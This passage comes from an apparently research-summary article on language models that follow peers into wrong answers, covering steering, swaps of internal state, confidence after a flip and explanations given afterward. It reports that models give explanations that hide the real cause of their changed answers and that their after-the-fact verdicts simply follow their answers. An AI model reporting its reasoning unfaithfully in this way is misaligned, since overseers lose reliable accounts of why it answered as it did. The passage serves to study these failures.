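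The researchers then strengthened or weakened the pattern artificially, a method called *steering*. Steering raised Gemma's acceptance of the proposed number from 37% to 53%, while a random change of the same size raised it by only 1.5 percentage points. Steering Llama hardly changed its answers at any layer, even though its internal state contained information about the last digit. The steered Qwen models fell between the two.

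This is better evidence of an unused check than the logic puzzles provide. It isn't conclusive, because another part of Llama's state may also carry the information and affect the answer. It also covers only one easy check, not everything the model could have detected about the number.

Another experiment examined whether a model's stated verdict reflects what determines its answer. Llama-3.1-8B initially adopted a wrong number on 28 of 60 problems. Replacing its internal state near the answer with the state from a run that hadn't adopted the number reduced this to zero. The researchers then used the J-lens to separate the part of the state that can be translated into words from the rest. Swapping only the translatable part changed nothing, and swapping only the rest again reduced adoption to zero. In Qwen3-8B, swapping the full state reduced adoption from 25 problems to 13, swapping the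 translatable part had no effect, and swapping the rest reduced adoption to 15.

When asked before answering, Llama called the proposed number correct on 58 of the 60 problems, with or without the swaps. After answering, it called the number correct on 29 problems in the normal runs and on none when the swap had stopped it from adopting the number. Its later verdict followed its answer, so asking a receiver afterward whether its peer was right isn't an independent check.

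The 58 verdicts also show that Llama hadn't recognized the errors, so it wasn't overruling its own correct judgment. The separation between the two parts of Llama's state also depends on the method used to divide it. With a different method, the interpretable part produced 75% of the full effect.

### Confidence and explanations after a flip

Hu and Qu found that their six models showed little uncertainty after following a peer into a wrong answer, so a user could seldom rely on low confidence as a warning. After a harmful flip, the models gave the new, wrong answer an average probability of 92%, and the probability was above 90% in 77% of cases. Before the flip, they had given the right answer an average probability of 90% and the wrong option that the prompt promoted an average of 6%.

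The promoted option's probability rose by 79 percentage points on average, to about 85%. If we treat these averages as a single case, the odds of the promoted option against the right answer rose at least 85-fold. On a four-option question, a single source that spread its errors evenly across the wrong options would have to be right about 97% of the time to justify that increase. Six independent sources could justify it with much lower reliability, but one line repeated six times could not. High confidence after a flip is therefore compatible with Bayes' rule in some of the conditions and hard to justify in others.

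Hu and Qu add that recalibrating the model's confidence never restored the original answer. It couldn't have, because their method divides every option's score by the same positive number, which doesn't change the option that ranks first. Their more useful finding is that initial confidence only weakly predicts which answers will flip. Given one answer that flipped and one that didn't, picking the one with lower initial confidence typically identified the flipped answer about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

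They also asked the models to explain their new answers after harmful flips. GPT-4o-mini sorted 3,578 explanations into four categories.

| What the explanation relied on | Unsourced answer | Numbered people | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content of the question | 95.0% | 86.3% | 76.4% |
| Other people or a consensus | 2.9% | 12.1% | 22.5% |
| Having reconsidered | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Repeating the answer without a reason | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

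Most explanations did not mention the inserted lines and read as if the model had simply thought about the question. The lines gave no reasons, but they probably caused most of the changed answers, since a plain re-ask changed only about 10% of right answers.

Hu and Qu label every reference to people or a consensus in an explanation as invented. That is fair when the prompt mentioned nobody, but when the prompt included an expert panel, an explanation that cites the experts may be an accurate report. Hu and Qu call this test exploratory. In a check of 60 explanations, the grader agreed only moderately with a human (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

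Agents in live debates don't always mention their peers. In Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates, Qwen agents referred to their peers only about a fifth of the time throughout, while the rate for Llama agents rose from 39% to 60%. A receiver's failure to mention its peers is therefore weak evidence that it reached its answer independently.

### How far these results reach

Batra and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 10 billion parameters, and Hu and Qu tested six that were no larger. Kawada and Kellis ran their checking experiments on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but their most detailed interventions cover only a few models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They also turned off the models' thinking mode, and their proposed answers came from users and tools instead of peer models. Users and tools had different effects, so the effect of a peer model could differ from both.

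Results from these models may not carry over to larger ones that reason at length before answering. Gemma-4-31B adopted fewer wrong answers when it wrote more, which suggests that such reasoning could matter. Outside researchers usually can't intervene on the internal states of closed models, though the companies that build them can. The early-answer test requires only a way to insert the start of a final answer and see how the model completes it.
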